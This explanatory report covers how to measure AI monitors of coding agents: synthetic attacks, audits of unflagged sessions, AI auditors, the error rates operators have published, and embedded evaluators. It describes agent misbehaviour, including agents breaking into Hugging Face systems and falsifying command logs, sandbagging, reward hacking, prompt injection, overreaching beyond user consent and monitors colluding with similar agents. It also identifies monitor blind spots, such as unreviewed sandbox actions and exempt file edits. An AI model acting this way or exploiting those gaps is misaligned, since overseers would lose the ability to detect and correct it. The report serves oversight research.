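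Anthropic used the same method to compare its monitor with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text was fake, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that the monitor allowed. Both the testers and the monitor let 110 commands through.

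The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless. The main limitation of the monitor's result is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so 89% is a poor forecast of its recall on subtle mistakes.

An operator can also use inserted cases to test everything that happens after a flag. GovAI, a policy research organization, examines how AI companies review their own agents' transcripts in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

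GovAI recommends that companies report the share of agent output that they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. If these figures are 90%, 80% and 75%, and attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored work, the process catches only 54% of attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). GovAI also asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, since a correct flag may come too late to limit the damage.

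All these figures depend on how closely the inserted cases resemble real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied Petri, a tool that stages artificial sessions to test how models behave, and scored its transcripts on how hard they were to distinguish from real ones. Giving Petri system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. Operators already have these resources and should build their inserted cases from them. They can then mix the cases with real sessions and ask someone to pick out the fakes.

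### Auditing the unflagged sessions

To estimate recall on real harms, somebody has to read sessions that the monitor did not flag. In the silent trial above, the monitor flagged 200 sessions, nine of them unsafe, and left 9,800 unflagged. Suppose reviewers audit a random 1,000 of those and find two unsafe sessions. Each audited session stands for 9.8, so the monitor missed about 20, and

recall ≈ 9 / (9 + 9.8 × 2) = 0.31

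A silent trial alone would have provided no evidence that the monitor was missing two thirds of the harms. But that two-thirds estimate depends on only two sessions. The 95% interval for the number of missed harms runs from 3 to 67, which puts recall between 12% and 75%.

Even if the audit had found no unsafe sessions, the monitor could still have missed as many as 27 at 95% confidence, and its recall could be as low as 25%. To show that recall was at least 90%, reviewers would have to rule out two or more misses. To do that, they would have to audit about 7,600 of the 9,800 sessions and find none unsafe.

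Collecting more traffic narrows the interval for recall more than auditing the same week more thoroughly. With ten times as many sessions, auditing the same proportion might uncover 20 unsafe ones, and the interval would shrink to roughly 23% to 43%.

Reviewers' mistakes matter much more in this audit than in a balanced benchmark. If reviewers label one safe session in 500 as unsafe, an audit of 1,000 sessions will produce two false finds on average, enough to account for the whole estimate of 20 misses. A second person should therefore confirm every find. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If reviewers recognize only half of the unsafe sessions they read, the true number of misses is about twice the estimate.

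Reviewers sometimes can't reach a verdict, so *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a range. Gemini cheated in 25.8% of runs if those without a verdict count as honest, and in 54.6% if they count as cheating. Leaving them out gives 36.2%, but that assumes cheating was as common in them as in the other runs. In the recall example, three undecided sessions among the 1,000 would lower the estimate from 31% to 16% if all three were unsafe.

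An audit also assumes that the agent has not tampered with the record. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model random audits and find that even rare ones can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which sessions will be audited. Audits used for measurement need the same two conditions. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems, and some developed ways to make a record of their commands appear to show different actions. Operators should therefore store logs where agents can't change them and draw the audit sample only after the sessions end.

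### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers can get more from the same effort by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, as long as they correct for it afterwards. If session *i* had a probability *pᵢ* of entering the audit, then

estimated misses = Σ 1/*pᵢ*

where the sum covers the unsafe sessions that the audit found. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged sessions have scores near the threshold. Reviewers read 400 of these and 600 of the other 9,000. An unsafe session from the first group counts as two, and one from the second counts as 15.

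If they find eight unsafe sessions near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimates are 16 misses and 36% recall. Without the weights, eight unsafe sessions in 1,000 would give estimates of 78 misses and 10% recall. If 16 of 20 missed sessions are near the threshold, this design cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 13 sessions to 8.5.

Most of the sessions that reviewers read should still come from the low-scoring group, because one unsafe session found there would raise the estimate from 16 misses to 31. Even if reviewers find none among 600 sessions, the group could still contain as many as 43. Reviewers who skipped this group could never discover an attack to which the monitor gave a low score. If a monitor outputs only yes or no, a second monitor's scores can determine which sessions to sample more heavily.

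### AI auditors

Reading a thousand agent sessions takes a long time, so operators will want language models to do it. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested this on transcripts from METR's MALT dataset. They reran METR's earlier tests on GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had staged most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

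A false-positive rate of 5% is too high for identifying individual unsafe sessions. If 2% of sessions are unsafe, which is close to the rate Zhang found for each severe behavior in public coding sessions, a monitor that caught every one would still raise more than two false alarms for every real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is.

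The second conclusion holds much better for common behavior than for rare harms. An analyst can correct an auditor's flag rate with

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.5% of sessions. The formula estimates that 2% of sessions are unsafe. If the false-positive rate on this traffic is really 6%, the correct estimate is 0.7%, and if it is 4%, the correct estimate is 3.3%. When a fifth of sessions are unsafe, the same one-point error changes the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

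A safer approach is to have the AI auditor read every session first and have people check everything it flags. In an audit of 1,000 sessions, people would then read only about 50. If they confirm two unsafe sessions and the auditor catches 80% of such cases, the estimated number of misses in the earlier example rises from 20 to about 25. People should also read some of the sessions the auditor cleared, because its recall on staged sandbagging may not carry over to the harms a company is monitoring for.

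The auditor may also share the monitor's blind spots, which would inflate the monitor's measured recall. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis while investigating the Hugging Face incident, which left about 1,300 transcripts. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

### What operators have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published error rates for the monitors in their coding agents. The table converts them all to errors.

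| Monitor | Cases | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Real calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% of safe calls blocked |
| Claude Code auto mode | Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Not published | 0.9% refused |
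| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overreaching actions | Not published | 9.7% missed |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% missed |
| Codex Auto-review | Trajectories from MonitoringBench (Hard) | Not published | 3.9% missed |

OpenAI has not published a figure for real incidents, the category in which Anthropic's monitor did worst, so the 9.7% and the 17% don't show that Auto-review is better at stopping overreaching agents. The 17% may also be too low, because the set of 52 actions it is based on excludes harms that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

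The 0.9% measures how often Auto-review disagreed with users, who make many mistakes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Auto-review may have been right to refuse some actions, and it may also have shared some of the users' mistaken approvals.

The miss rate for injections depends on which attacks are counted. It was 0.7% for attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that most of the added misses were not judged serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

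OpenAI's recall figures all exclude actions Codex takes inside its sandbox, where it can work without review. In an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review judged the other 720 and refused seven. A harmful edit inside the sandbox would make the product less safe without lowering the monitor's measured recall.

A monitor's effect is hard to separate from the agent's own resistance to attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by running 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without the monitor, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to stop.

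GPT-5.6 Sol was a better test, since attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 69%, although its recall on OpenAI's synthetic injections was 99.3%. The two figures measure different things, and some harmful browser actions may never have reached Auto-review. Still, a customer who expected it to stop 99% of attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection in these scenarios. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

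### When authorization is ambiguous

An independent test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic did. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the scope or risk of the action is not. The requests involve canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files or branches, and each has a definite set of permitted targets. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far (95% interval 74% to about 87%).

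The cases explain much of the difference. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the monitor, because auto mode exempts edits that users can undo through version control. The 81% therefore measures the whole permission system and overstates how often the monitor itself misjudges an action.

AmPermBench also concentrates on the monitor's main weakness. Anthropic examined the misses among its 52 real incidents and found that the monitor had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history. The two published rates are compatible, because a system that misses 81% of ambiguous cases and 10% of the rest would miss 17% overall if a tenth of its cases were ambiguous.

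Deployment performance also depends on what the monitor reads. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) used AmPermBench to test the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers don't read tool results, so if a user says "cancel my job", neither can use a list of jobs to identify which one is the user's. The Codex checker reads shortened results and can run its own queries. According to the paper's title, checkers do better when the authorized scope is explicit. A company forecasting its own miss rate should therefore find out how often its users don't state that scope explicitly.

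### Predictive validity

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict later results in the field. To measure it, a developer has to record a forecast before launch where nobody can revise it. The forecast should specify the monitor's version and threshold, the traffic and period it covers, the measure and its unit, and an interval. The interval should allow for both chance and differences between the test and the field.

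One comparison reveals little, because a bad test can be right by luck. The table gives invented results for three monitors at two companies.

| Monitor and site | Forecast recall (90% interval) | Field recall |
|---|---|---|
| A, first site | 90% (85% to 95%) | 72% |
| B, first site | 84% (78% to 90%) | 76% |
| C, first site | 78% (70% to 86%) | 61% |
| A, second site | 86% (80% to 92%) | 70% |
| B, second site | 80% (73% to 87%) | 75% |
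| C, second site | 75% (66% to 84%) | 58% |

Only one of the six field results falls within its interval, so the forecasts were far too confident. Every forecast was also too high, by 13.5 points on average, which suggests lowering them by a fixed amount. The average error at the first site was 14.3 points, and subtracting that from the forecasts for the second site reduces their average error from 12.7 points to 4.6.

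The correction doesn't help a developer choose a monitor, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The test ranked A first at both sites, but B did better at both. A developer could still use this test with the correction to get a rough estimate of recall, but should look for another test to pick the best monitor.

Field results would also have wide intervals, like the 12% to 75% in the audit example, so many comparisons would be inconclusive. Forecasts of false-positive rates are much quicker to check because safe sessions are plentiful. A time-ordered test is useful practice, but its later cases are still limited to those that someone collected and labeled.

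No operator of an action monitor appears to have published a comparison of the monitor's test scores with its performance in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Medicine offers a precedent for gathering the missing evidence. Mirto and colleagues note that European law requires makers of medical devices to keep collecting evidence about them after they go on sale.

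### What outside evaluators would need

Operators have an interest in a good result, so several organizations want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) presents Apollo Research's proposal for testing specific claims about the monitors of a company's internal agents. The first three claims concern coverage, capability and trust. The capability claim is that the monitors would detect an agent operating inside the company but outside the company's control.

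An empty incident log can't confirm that claim, because the log would be empty whether no agent had gone rogue or the monitors had missed one that did. Readers can use the methods in this section to decide what evidence to ask for.

| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Monitors cover all internal deployments | A full inventory of agents, and the share of actions monitored in each type of deployment |
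| Monitors would detect a rogue agent | Results on attacks that the evaluator inserted without warning, and audits of unflagged sessions that the evaluator drew at random |
| The monitors are trustworthy | Tests of whether a monitor goes easy on agents built from the same model, and logs that neither can alter |

A company that chose its own audit sample could leave out embarrassing sessions, even unintentionally. Evaluators therefore need direct access to the logs, the scores of unflagged sessions and the decisions of human reviewers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends employee-like access, continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should control what they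 publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Access alone won't improve a monitor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight.

The first trials are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert oversight and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If real subversion is rare, four months may produce too few cases to estimate a monitor's recall in the field, in which case most of the evidence will have to come from inserted attacks. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will need that information to know whether the evaluators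 drew their own random sample or saw only sessions OpenAI selected.
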